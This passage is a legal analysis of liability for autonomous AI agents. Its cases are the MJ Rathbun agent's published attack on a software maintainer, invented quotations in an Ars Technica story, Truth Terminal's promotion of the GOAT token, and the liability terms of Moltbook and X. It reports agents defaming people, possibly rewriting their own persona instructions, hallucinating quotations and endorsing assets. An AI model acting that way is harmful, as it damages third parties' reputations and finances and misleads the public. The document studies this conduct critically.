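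Logs could settle most of this, but the public can see only what the agent did on GitHub and its blog. The useful records would be the operator's timestamped messages, the agent's session transcripts and dated versions of the persona file, though an operator could doctor all of these before releasing them. The model companies' records would be harder to fake. Since the persona file goes to the model on every turn, a company that kept its records from 10 and 11 February would have the version the agent was using when it wrote the attack, probably along with any recent order from the operator. But the operator switched between providers, so those records would be scattered among several companies, and some may have deleted theirs.

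| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | What the logs would contain | What the operator would answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator wrote a combative persona file and the agent did the rest | 75%, together with the next row | An unchanged file and no message about Shambaugh before the attack | Careless setup and supervision |
| The agent made its own file combative | See above | A series of edits by the agent | Letting it rewrite its instructions unwatched |
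| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | An order, or a draft that the operator saw | The attack itself |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No agent sessions matching the posts | The attack itself |

The same person is responsible in all four rows. The logs would show how much that person did wrong, which matters for damages and for how people judge them, but Shambaugh would need only their name to know whom to sue.

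### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

On 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about the attack that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog, which he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that false content can become "part of a persistent public record". Shambaugh pointed out that a major news outlet had now added false information about him to such a record.

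Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs that collect web pages, so he guessed that someone at Ars had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page. The reporter did blame AI tools, according to Pixel Envy. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* includes a rueful remark, apparently the reporter's, about being "tripped up by AI hallucination".

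Ars took the story down. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes a note from the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, who admitted that publishing the quotations had breached the site's written policy and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. He said a review of recent work had found no other cases and that this one appeared to be isolated.

Within a few days, Shambaugh had received two apologies for falsehoods that a language model had probably generated. The one on the agent's blog didn't commit anyone to anything, but Fisher's came from a named editor who had withdrawn the story and would have to explain himself if it happened again.

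### Whether the operator was negligent

A defamation suit in an American court would face an early problem, because much of the attack was opinion. A judge would probably not treat "prejudiced" as a provable statement of fact, so Shambaugh would have to rely on the invented details. If the court regarded him as a private individual, he would also have to show that the operator was at least negligent.

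The operator had given the agent a blog and told it to write about its dealings with other people, so it is easy to argue that they should have taken reasonable care over what it published. It is harder to say whether they could have foreseen an attack. They could point out that even Shambaugh calls the incident the first of its kind.

One answer to this, which Yao (2026) discusses in *Acting with AI*, is to ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. The operator couldn't have known that the agent would write about Shambaugh, but software told to hold strong opinions, stand its ground and blog often will quite likely publish something unfair about a person who disagrees with it. Yao accepts that this reasoning helps establish a duty of care, but thinks it doesn't settle how to divide the fault when several parties shaped the result. Other operators will find it harder to claim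 they were surprised. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent called Tom that blogged angrily about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it.

Next, a court would ask what a careful person would have done. The operator could have kept blog posts, or at least those that named someone, as drafts until they had read them. On a hobby project with no deadlines, this would have taken a few minutes a day. The operator's instruction, "You respond, dont ask me," is damaging evidence because it suggests that they had a chance to look and declined.

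The operator's clearest failure was leaving the post uncorrected after publication. The agent told them about the criticism, so they knew something had gone wrong and could have read the post. They later published a statement on the blog, so they could presumably have taken the attack down or put a correction above it. Instead, they offered advice about professionalism. Leaving the agent on for six more days also looks reckless, but it attacked no one else in that time, so a court would probably blame any further harm to Shambaugh on the uncorrected post.

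Damages would be uncertain. Many strangers believed the agent, but Shambaugh's own posts also won him a lot of sympathy, and the harm from hostile comments is hard to measure in money.

### How *Acting with AI* divides the fault

Yao, at Stanford, uses the Rathbun incident as a worked example and calls it the reputational attack agent. The method is to find the point where the agent departed from the task its operator set. A court would examine the harmful step by itself and look in the logs for the answers to four questions.

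The court would ask whether a person set an overall objective. The operator did, and it was to fix bugs, respond on GitHub and blog about it. The court would also ask whether the agent had permission for the kind of action it took, and the agent did have permission to publish. Finally, it would ask whether the step crossed a high-risk line, for instance by affecting a third party or having legal consequences, without anyone confirming it. Publishing an attack on a named person plainly did.

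The remaining question is whether the logged steps link the harm to the operator's objective, as a means of achieving it. If they do, Yao applies the control test from the law on contractors. Someone who hires a contractor for a result and leaves the method to him is generally not liable for wrongs he commits along the way, but an employer who controls how the work is done generally is. If the agent replaced the objective with one of its own, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the old legal term for abandoning one's work for private purposes. An employer isn't liable for wrongs committed on a frolic.

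Yao thinks the Rathbun case shifted towards a frolic when the agent turned criticism of its code into a personal attack. That is debatable even by Yao's own test, because the operator wanted code accepted and shaming Shambaugh was a nasty way to pursue that goal.

Both comparisons tend to shift liability from the operator towards the developer. Applied mechanically, they would favour an operator who tells an agent "you respond, dont ask me", since the less an operator supervises, the more they resemble a customer who hires a plumber and goes out for the day. But the customer can leave the plumber unsupervised because the plumber is a trained adult whom a neighbour can sue for flooding the flat below, whereas nobody can sue MJ Rathbun.

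Yao avoids that result by treating the operator's carelessness separately. In the worked case, whether the operator was careless depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. This operator gave the agent nearly full autonomy in writing and responded to the complaints with five words. Yao also argues that a user who knowingly switches an agent to an autonomous mode may bear more of the fault. Even then, permission to send replies doesn't include permission to make up damaging facts about people.

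Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would require developers to build software that gets confirmation before any high-risk action, shows users how certain its claims are and where they come from, checks periodically that it is still doing what the user wanted, and keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Yao would hold a developer mainly liable if its system could publish damaging claims without these safeguards.

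It is hard to say whether OpenClaw would be held liable. It offers approval settings that would have stopped the post, but the operator could run an agent with a public blog without using them. It is also free software, and American product liability law mostly covers commercial sellers. The model companies are even further removed from the post. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked on their websites, which suggests that developers can prevent some of these attacks. But a company that sees only part of an agent's work may not be able to tell whether an angry blog post is meant for publication or is only a writing exercise.

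Yao would also let courts hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging. The rule targets companies that might keep poor records on purpose, but it could also apply to this operator, who ran the agent on a machine they controlled. If the operator couldn't produce the messages from those 59 hours, a court following Yao could assume that the messages would have hurt the operator's case. No court has adopted the framework.

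### Whether autonomy leaves nobody responsible

Some philosophers and lawyers think cases like this one expose a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias for the argument. The argument assumes that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that controlling a machine means being able to predict what it will do. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict the behavior of a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, so neither controls it. The machine can't bear responsibility either, so on this argument nobody is responsible.

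MJ Rathbun fits this argument well, especially if it rewrote its own persona file. In that case the operator didn't write the instructions that led to the attack, OpenClaw's developers had never heard of Shambaugh, and the company whose model produced the text may have seen only a fragment of the project. Mukherjee and Chang think the problem grows when agents create other agents. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it launches helper programs that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer made a general-purpose tool, and no one can sue the programs.

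The usual reply is that running an agent unsupervised is a choice the operator can answer for. The argument for a responsibility gap works only if the operator had to predict the particular attack, but it was enough to predict that the agent would publish things they hadn't read, since they had set it up to do so. People reason the same way about drunk drivers, who may have little control over the car when they crash but had much more when they decided to drive. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog compared the operator to someone who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it.

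Mukherjee and Chang also trace the harm back to people. They would have courts examine the goals a system pursued, what it was able to predict, and the safeguards around it, as observable stand-ins for intent, foresight and care. A court would then work out which people had shaped each one. For MJ Rathbun, the safeguards are the most revealing, because the operator kept the agent away from their own data but put no safeguards between it and the public.

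This reply is convincing for the Rathbun case, but it makes the operator answerable only for carelessness, and the attack reads like the work of someone with a grudge. If the agent acted alone, there may have been no grudge. That makes little difference to a negligence claim, but it raises Ohm's problem wherever the law requires intent.

Suppose, too, that the food bank's director had written strict rules, required approval for any post that named a person, and read the log every evening. If the agent still defamed the baker by describing him without naming him, she might not have been negligent, and he would have nobody to recover his losses from. Yao concedes that fault-based rules can leave victims without compensation, and suggests strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund for such cases. Strict liability would make the director pay because she chose to run the agent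 and benefits from it, even for errors that no amount of care could have prevented. The risk that this might put small charities off using agents is worth debating, but it doesn't excuse the Rathbun operator, who took almost no care.

### Finding the person behind the agent

All of this assumes that Shambaugh could find the operator. Attribution means tracing a post to the agent that made it and to the human behind that agent. The agent's account was public from the start, but its operator remained unknown until they chose to write. Even then, Shambaugh had only an unsigned statement on the agent's blog, which the agent could have written itself. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

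In the United States, the maintainer could sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order GitHub to hand over the account's email and IP addresses. Many courts would first require him to show a plausible case and try to notify the operator. This requirement protects anonymous critics from companies that want to unmask them, but meeting it costs money, and the search might end at a throwaway email address. If he sued GitHub instead, Section 230 would very probably protect it as the blog's host.

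In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a system that would record an agent's owner before anything went wrong. They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each thing an agent does to a human, from "thick" identification, which sorts agents into stable units with consistent goals so that the law can penalise the right one. Sorting them is difficult because agents can copy themselves, split up and vanish, and one agent may run on several models, as MJ Rathbun did.

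Their solution to both is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would record its owner and its public key, a long number that anyone can use to check its digital signatures. Its agents would sign their actions with a matching private key. A site like GitHub could check a signature against the registered key in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a bank's website is real. The A-corp could also give an agent a limited credential, such as one that let it submit code but not publish a blog.

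Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to demand such credentials voluntarily, but don't think this will be enough, because strangers can't choose whose agent injures them and some platforms would prefer not to know who is behind an agent. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require registration for agents that take public-facing actions, make businesses and platforms check for it, and punish those that don't. They also describe a lighter version covering mainly high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, which would probably not apply to a coding agent with a blog.

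Thin identification would have given Shambaugh the operator's name. The rest of the proposal might have helped the operator more than Shambaugh. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which an owner normally risks only what they have put into the A-corp, and a hobbyist might put in almost nothing. They respond that courts could reach the owner's personal assets if the A-corp had too little money, and that owners would remain liable for their own negligence. Shambaugh would therefore make much the same negligence argument as he would today, but against a named person.

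The case for thick identification is that owners can't watch everything their agents do, so the law needs to influence agents directly by threatening the resources they need. But this works only if an agent has resources to lose and takes account of the threat. In MJ Rathbun's case, the operator could have prevented the attack by reading the agent's blog post before it was published.

### What registration would cost anonymous speakers

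People often have good reasons to write anonymously. An employee may want to expose dangerous practices at work, or a dissident may fear the police. American law gives them considerable protection. In 1995, in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. If someone like her used an agent today to publish her arguments and answer replies, compulsory registration would put her name in a government file before she had said anything false about anyone.

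Arbel and colleagues point out that people acting for themselves would face no new checks, and say that an agent's credential needn't ordinarily reveal its owner to the other party. They compare it to a card payment, where the shop learns that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is. This fits poorly with the rest of their design, in which A-corps disclose their owners when they form and "publicly tie AI actions to known humans". If anyone can look up the owner from the A-corp's number, the credential gives the owner very little privacy.

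A sealed registry would do less damage. Readers could see that an agent was registered, but only a court could open the file, and only after the claimant had met the test that now protects John Doe defendants. Shambaugh could have used one without exposing every hobbyist whose bot posts opinions. A whistleblower would still have to trust that the government would keep the file sealed and that hackers wouldn't get into it, and some would sensibly decide not to use an agent.

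The burden would also fall mainly on people who obey the rule. Platforms can check a credential when an agent presents one, but they would still have to detect agents that don't. MJ Rathbun was easy to spot because it didn't hide that it was an agent. An operator who wanted to attack a maintainer and stay hidden could paste an agent's post into an ordinary account by hand and never register anything.

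## Truth Terminal and agents that promote tokens

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, openly ran Truth Terminal, an agent with its own X account, and said publicly that he approved its posts. In October 2024 the account endorsed a new cryptocurrency token called GOAT, whose total market value rose from about $1.8 million to more than $800 million in roughly two weeks. Strangers had given some of the tokens to Ayrey and some to a wallet he kept for the agent. Many buyers still treated the endorsement as the agent's own choice.

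### How the agent came to endorse GOAT

In March 2024 Ayrey set up a website where two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus exchanged messages endlessly. One conversation produced a joke religion about "goatse", an obscene image that people used to shock each other on the early web. Ayrey then fine-tuned one of Meta's open Llama models, training it further on a small body of text. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that about 500 megabytes had been enough.

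Ayrey had wanted a copy of himself. According to Pirate Wires, an online magazine, a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused his requests, and the result was a crude, attention-seeking character obsessed with the goatse religion. Because the mistake was in the model itself, Ayrey would have had to retrain it or catch its effects post by post, whereas the food bank's director can delete a bad line from her persona file.

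The account opened on 17 June 2024. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the project $50,000 in bitcoin, and crypto traders began to follow it. On 10 October the agent posted that "Goatseus Maximus" would fulfil a prophecy and that it would keep writing about him until he existed. Within hours someone had created a memecoin of that name, GOAT for short, on a website where anyone can issue one. A memecoin is a token whose price depends mostly on the popularity of a joke. Issuing GOAT cost less than $2, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024). Ayrey denied any part in creating it, and the issuer stayed anonymous.

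The Information reports that the agent hyped GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey. But Unchained, a crypto news site, quotes a message in which he told the agent, "Apparently you've goaded the degens into making a goatse memecoin" ("degens" are reckless traders), and reports that the full endorsement followed it. On 11 October the account posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" (the blockchain GOAT runs on). GOAT's holders had also been tagging the account constantly. Ayrey's message did not tell the agent to promote anything, but it seems to conflict with his later statement that he did not inject messaging into the agent's prompts.

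CoinDesk put the token's market capitalisation at $300 million by 16 October. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* put it above $800 million less than two weeks after the launch, and Pirate Wires gives a peak of $1.3 billion. Market capitalisation is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, so these figures greatly overstate what buyers had paid or could have got back. The token had lost most of that value by the following spring.

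On 12 October the agent's wallet received more than 1.9 million GOAT. About nine days later, Ayrey disclosed that he held another 1.25 million. The two holdings came to roughly 0.3% of the supply, and at the peak price his own holding would have been worth about $1.6 million on paper. According to ChainCatcher, he said that the tokens were gifts and that he hadn't traded since the hype began because he knew too much about how the system worked for trading to be fair.

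*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats Truth Terminal as the most famous agent with a crypto wallet. But the agent could not sign transactions when the press began calling it a millionaire. Ayrey controlled the wallet and planned to move it to a legal entity.

### Approving a post as publishing it

Ayrey wrote in July 2024 that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*. CoinDesk reports that he approved posts before publication but described the thinking, memories and replies as the bot's own. He also shaped the drafts themselves. He told Agnew that he selected among branches, the alternative continuations a model can generate from the same text, and steered towards the ones that seemed new.

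It is harder to say what Ayrey would block. He mentioned "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet" to Pirate Wires while discussing his wish for an expert on childhood trauma to work with the model. After GOAT took off, he also built a filter to reduce the agent's dealings with crypto accounts. Neither amounts to a rule about endorsing tokens he held. The screening can't have been very strict, since the account once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw the agent into a bathtub with a microwave. Either Ayrey approved that post or he had stopped reading everything by then.

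By Ayrey's own account, Truth Terminal had the narrowest of the three degrees of delegation, in which a person reads each draft. That makes him the publisher of its posts, whoever composed them. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 American libel case, a civil rights committee had supplied the advertisement, but nobody doubted that the newspaper had published it. The dispute was about what the newspaper knew. Ayrey would also be the publisher under the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's test, which asks whether someone participated in or authorised the publication. Where he chose one continuation out of several, his role was closer to writing than if he had only approved a draft.

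Ayrey bears some responsibility for the posts he approved, even if he let them through because they were funny or strange and not because he agreed with them. An editor may also print a letter he thinks is nonsense, but the letter has a writer who can answer for it, and these posts don't. If approval didn't count here, a person could run a promotional account and choose every word it published without being responsible for any of them.

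Section 230 probably does not protect Ayrey, because it covers only words that come from another "person or entity". A program is probably neither, and Ayrey had trained this one. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the statute could protect a man who had chosen a stranger's email and sent it to his mailing list, so selecting material is not enough to lose that protection.

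Approving a post also shows that the operator knew about it. An operator who gave standing permission can say he had no idea the post existed, but Ayrey would have read the endorsement and known what he owned. The first endorsement, on 11 October, may have been disinterested, because it came a day before the large gift to the agent's wallet and it is unclear when Ayrey received his own tokens. After the gifts, he had a financial interest in any praise for GOAT that he approved.

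### Endorsement and financial promotion

In the United States, the FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how section 5 of the FTC Act applies to endorsements. An endorser must clearly disclose any connection to the seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement, whether or not the endorser intends to deceive anyone. A gift can be such a connection even if the seller didn't ask for praise in return. Since 2023, the guides have defined an endorser as a party that is, or appears to be, an individual, group or institution. That definition is broad enough to include a character played by software.

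The FTC would still have trouble applying its guides to GOAT, because the guides are written for endorsements made on behalf of an advertiser, and these tokens came from strangers who had no known agreement with Ayrey. He could also point out that the agent had posted its wallet address, so anyone could look up what it held, and that he had said on X that he owned some GOAT. This second defence is weak, because the FTC expects a disclosure where readers of the endorsement will notice it, and few people check a blockchain when they read a post.

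Securities law is stricter about paid promotion. Section 17(b) of the Securities Act requires anyone paid by an issuer, underwriter or dealer to publicise a security to disclose the payment and its amount. In 2022, Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges over an Instagram post about a token. But in February 2025, SEC staff stated that typical memecoins are not securities. Although the statement doesn't bind courts, it makes a case over GOAT unlikely. A token that promised buyers a share of an agent's trading profits would carry much more legal risk.

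Britain's rule fits agents best. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a person acting in the course of business may not communicate an invitation or inducement to invest unless an authorised firm makes or approves it, or an exemption applies. Parliament extended this to most crypto tokens in October 2023. The rule covers messages from abroad that can have an effect in the UK. "Communicate" includes causing a communication to be made, so not reading the agent's posts doesn't excuse an operator. Breach is a crime even if the speaker meant no harm, although taking all reasonable precautions is a defence. Ayrey's best argument would be that an art experiment is not a business, but that argument would weaken as the tokens gained value.

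Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argued at the time that Ayrey had duties about promotion, truthful advertising and disclosure because he owned the assets and could shut the agent down. It named the right person, but it did not distinguish between rules that have quite different requirements.

### Manipulation, and whose intent would count

Market manipulation is the most serious charge, and in the United States it usually depends on the accused's state of mind. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission can act against fraud in sales of crypto tokens if the person acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2021 it sued John McAfee, the antivirus entrepreneur, alleging that he had secretly bought tokens, recommended them on Twitter and sold them as the price rose. He died before the case went to trial.

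If McAfee had used an agent and approved its posts, the case would have been almost the same, because the regulator would look at what he knew and planned. Ayrey's situation differs from the one alleged against McAfee mainly in that Ayrey said he hadn't sold. The wallets' public records make that claim easier to check than most claims about motives.

An operator's intent is harder to establish when he has given the agent standing permission to post. Suppose he buys a token and lets his agent talk about any subject, and the agent praises that token. He may not have intended any particular post. A prosecutor would have to argue that he was reckless to let the agent discuss an asset he held, and would need the operator's messages and trading records to show it. The prosecutor could not rely on the agent's "intent" instead, for the reason Ohm gave about the hacking laws.

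The person who intends to manipulate the market may also be an outsider. A trader might buy a token, get an agent to praise it and sell an hour later. Criminal law has long treated someone who acts through an unwitting messenger as the offender, so the trader could be guilty of manipulation even if the operator was only careless. For GOAT, investigators would want to know who issued the token, who sent the gifts and when those people sold.

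MiCA, the European Union's crypto regulation, depends less on proving a plan. Under it, a person commits manipulation by taking a position in a token, voicing an opinion on it in the media, and profiting from the effect on the price, without properly disclosing the conflict of interest when voicing the opinion. Its related ban on spreading false information also covers people who should have known the information was false. These rules took effect on 30 December 2024, too late to cover the GOAT endorsement. They could apply to an operator who posts about his own holdings today, but only if the token trades, or is about to trade, on a platform the regulation covers.

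As of December 2026, there was no known enforcement action or court ruling over Truth Terminal's posts about GOAT.

### When outsiders take control

Traders tried to influence Truth Terminal by talking to it and sending it gifts. On 28 October 2024, a hacker took over Ayrey's own X account and lured people into $400,000 of scam purchases, according to Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website*. Someone also apparently took over a GOAT website that the agent had promoted and stole from its visitors.

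A later case involved aixbt, an agent that comments on crypto tokens for hundreds of thousands of followers on X and has its own token. In March 2025 an outsider gained control over some of its actions and made it transfer 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The price of its token fell roughly 15%. aixbt's maintainer, known as rxbt, said publicly that nobody had talked the language model into the transfer. He moved the system to new servers, replaced its keys and suspended access to its control panel.

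That distinction affects who is responsible. An operator who lets an agent read strangers' posts has accepted that they will influence what it publishes, but he hasn't accepted a break-in. He isn't responsible for what an intruder posts, though he may have been negligent about security. Followers can't easily tell an intruder's posts from the agent's own. People suspect a hack when a sober company suddenly recommends an obscure coin, but Truth Terminal did so routinely.

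### Why followers trusted the machine

GOAT was one of millions of memecoins. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* suggests that buyers had a reason to choose it over the rest because its creation by AI agents had been "months in the making". In *Truth Terminal*, a podcast summary on their investment firm's website, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) called the bot autonomous and said it generated its content independently. People discount praise from a celebrity because they assume somebody paid for it, but an agent seems to have no need for money and no friends to please.

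On 20 October the account wrote "grouops" for "groups", and followers decided that a human must be typing. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that GOAT fell by nearly 60%, losing more than $150 million in market value, before it partly recovered. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling got worse the more of X it read. Memecoin prices are volatile, so the typo may not account for the whole fall. Still, buyers seem to have cared whether a human wrote the posts, since Ayrey's approval of them had been public since July without scaring buyers off. Legal responsibility depends more on who released the posts and what he owned.

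Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* calls this kind of marketing "AI-washing" and accuses Ayrey of keeping his own decisions quiet. The second charge is too harsh, because he had spoken publicly about approving posts. But he benefited from the impression that the AI acted independently, whether or not he encouraged it, because each report of an AI choosing its own coin brought attention to a token he held.

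The attention then drew promoters to the agent. By late October people had sent its wallet more than 300 different tokens, most of them worthless, because anyone who inspected the wallet would see the tokens' names. By giving away a few tokens, a promoter got an advertisement and a chance of an endorsement. This worked for Fartcoin, which took its theme from the agent's posts and reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes GOAT's rise as an illustration of "hyperstition", the idea that a fiction can make itself real by spreading. The mechanism was fairly mundane. The agent wrote about an imaginary thing, a trader created a token based on it, and the agent could then recommend the token.

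Later projects had this conflict of interest from the start. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of crypto investment agents, found that several had funded themselves by launching memecoins, which tied the price of the agent's token to the speculative booms in memecoins. It warns that people mistake a rising token price for good trading by the agent. An operator in this position profits when the agent attracts attention, even if its advice is poor.

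A note beside each endorsement saying that the operator had approved the post and held the token would have corrected the false impression that the agent was independent, but it might not have saved buyers much money. Blockworks doubted that the average buyer cared about Ayrey's role, and a trader who expects to sell to someone more gullible can buy without believing that the agent is independent.

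## Moltbook's and X's terms, which make users responsible for their agents

Courts and regulators usually get involved only after an agent has done damage. Platforms can try to settle who is responsible beforehand, in the terms users accept when they open an account. Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, rewrote its terms to account for autonomous software in March 2026, days after Meta bought it, and X did the same in October.

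### Moltbook's terms before and after Meta bought it

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Only agents are supposed to post there, while their owners watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some appeared to be founding a religion about crustaceans or writing manifestos against humanity. When Meta bought the site, it hired the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, for its AI division.

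Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) originally had five short clauses. An owner claimed an agent by logging in with an X account, and each account could claim only one. The content clause made agents "responsible for the content they post" and owners responsible for monitoring and managing them.

The first half of that clause had no legal effect. An owner who relied on it against someone the agent had defamed would be making the argument that failed for Air Canada. The second half was more sensible because it required something a person can do. An owner who read the log every day and removed bad posts had arguably complied, even if they missed a false one.

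Meta replaced these terms with much longer ones. Under the main change, which Meta printed in bold capitals, agents "are not granted any legal eligibility" and users agree that they are "solely responsible" for their AI agents, including anything the agents do or fail to do (quoted in Shapiro, 2026, *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*). Digital Today gives a similar account and credits it to a Business Insider report of 16 March.

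| Subject | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for posts | The agent | The user alone |
| The owner's task | Monitor and manage the agent | Answer for whatever the agent does or fails to do |
| The agent's legal position | Not mentioned | No "legal eligibility" |
| Accuracy of posts | Not mentioned | No guarantee, and users agree not to rely on them in place of their own judgment |
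| Minimum age | Not mentioned | 13, with a parent's agreement for younger users |

"Legal eligibility" isn't an established legal term. Meta presumably meant that an agent can't hold rights under the terms, which was already true. The bigger change is to the standard for owners. The January clause was close to negligence law, because an owner's responsibility depended on how well they watched their agent. Under the March clause, owners are responsible to Moltbook even for posts they couldn't have prevented by watching more closely.

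Agents do much of the reading on Moltbook, and an agent can't take the warning about accuracy into account unless somebody puts it in the agent's context.

Meta later applied the same idea to advertising. Since 30 October 2026, its terms have made advertisers solely responsible for the changes that Meta's AI makes to their ads, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*. This goes further than the Moltbook clause, because Meta's own software makes the changes.

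### What X changed in October

According to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), users are responsible for their use of X, including "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". X announced the new terms on 9 September 2026 and treated anyone who kept using the service from 9 October as having agreed to them.

The October wording changes less than it seems to, because X's terms of 15 January 2026, archived by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, already made users responsible for "inputs, prompts, outputs" and anything else they created through X. The new wording also covers actions. This matters most for tools that X itself supplies, which might follow an account or buy something without producing any text. The food bank's agent runs on OpenClaw and isn't an X feature, but the older wording already covered whatever it posted from the charity's account. X separately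 requires automated accounts to carry a label.

Elon Musk has promised users more than the terms do. According to RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026), he said in October that his company would cover the cost if its Grok agent made a mistaken purchase, but he gave no details, and the company's policy holds the user responsible. A customer who wanted the money back would have to argue that Musk's remark outweighs the written policy. The FTC might take more interest in the remark, as it did in DoNotPay's promises about its AI service.

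The rest of the October changes concern lawsuits. Users outside the European Union, the UK and the EFTA states (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) must bring disputes in Texas courts under Texas law, or go to arbitration if those courts can't be used. Where the law allows, both sides waive jury trials and, as before, class actions. These waivers also cover X's corporate affiliates. Hutchinson (2026) points out in *X adds new anti-lawsuit provision to terms of service* that X was defending a class action when it announced them.

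According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, the courts are those of Wichita or Tarrant County, and any arbitrator would be a retired federal judge. Users have one year to bring a federal claim and two years and a day to bring one under state law. The extra day is probably there because Texas law voids contract terms that allow less than two years. ConductAtlas also says the terms cap X's total liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid. European users have somewhat more protection, because X concedes that its choice of Irish law can't override the mandatory rules of their own countries.

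### What the terms mean for the baker

Suppose the food bank is American and its agent publishes the false reply about the bakery on X. Four claims could follow, and the terms affect each one differently.

The baker's most obvious claim is against the charity, and the terms barely affect it. He can sue in his own state, and the $100 cap doesn't apply because it limits only X's liability. Outsiders generally can't enforce other people's contracts, so despite the charity's promise to X, he still has to prove every element of defamation. At best the promise is useful evidence, because a charity that has accepted responsibility for its account will find it awkward to argue that nobody expected it to check the posts.

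The baker could also try suing X. In a clause of its terms that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026, X denies liability "to you or others" for what users do, but it can't bind people who never agreed to the terms. Section 230 protects X from the baker's claim even without those terms.

Where no such statute applies, the clause gives X very little protection against outsiders. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform must let people report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knows about an illegal post and leaves it up. X can't transfer those duties to the food bank by contract. The United States imposes a narrower duty through the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

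The clause helps X most in a dispute with the charity itself. X can suspend the account without finding out whether the director, the model or a stranger's trick question led to the reply, because the charity has agreed to be responsible in any case. If X had to pay someone over the post, it could also try to recover the money from the charity, but that would be harder because a promise to be "responsible" is vaguer than a promise to reimburse.

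The last possible claim is the charity's against X, whose terms could cost the charity a lot of money. Suppose the charity had used one of X's autonomous features instead of OpenClaw, a fault in the feature had produced the reply, and a court had ordered the charity to pay the baker $20,000. To recover any of it, the charity would have to argue its case in Texas, without a jury, about a feature whose use it had accepted responsibility for. If the cap held and the charity had a free account, it could recover $100 and would bear the other $19,900.

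If the baker also has an X account, that wouldn't affect his claim against the charity, but it could matter if Grok repeated the accusation and he sued the company behind it, now called SpaceXAI, which X's terms name as an affiliate. Ashley St. Clair faces a similar problem. She went to court in New York, alleging that Grok had generated explicit images of her and spread them on X. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk's side then sued her in Texas and invoked the terms attached to her X account. Treating such a claim as a dispute about her use of X is a stretch, since Grok could have produced the same images if she had never opened an account.

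### Whether users have agreed at all

Even users aren't always bound by the terms. Goldman describes two rulings from October 2026 that went opposite ways. In *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, customers complained that the company had tricked them into automatically renewing Grok subscriptions, and SpaceXAI asked the court to send the case to arbitration. The judge refused because Rose had signed up by clicking a button near the top of the screen, the notice about the terms was at the very bottom, and nothing required him to confirm that he had seen it.

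In *Chen v. X Corp.*, a New York court enforced the choice of Texas in X's terms against a man who sued without a lawyer over the closure of his account. The link to the terms was near the sign-up button, and he later clicked "Got It" on a pop-up about an update. Goldman doubts that clicking "Got It" amounts to agreement and thinks a competent lawyer might have won the point.

An operator who leaves the account to an agent could also object that she never saw the notice. The food bank's agent posts with an access key, so the director may not open X for months and may never see a pop-up. X would reply that continued use is enough to accept the terms and that every post by the agent is use. X might well win, because under UETA, the American statute on electronic contracts, an agent's conduct can form a contract that nobody reviewed. But a court that cares whether the notice reached a human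 would have reason to hesitate, and X could avoid the problem by emailing the director.

### Outsiders could rewrite an agent's posts

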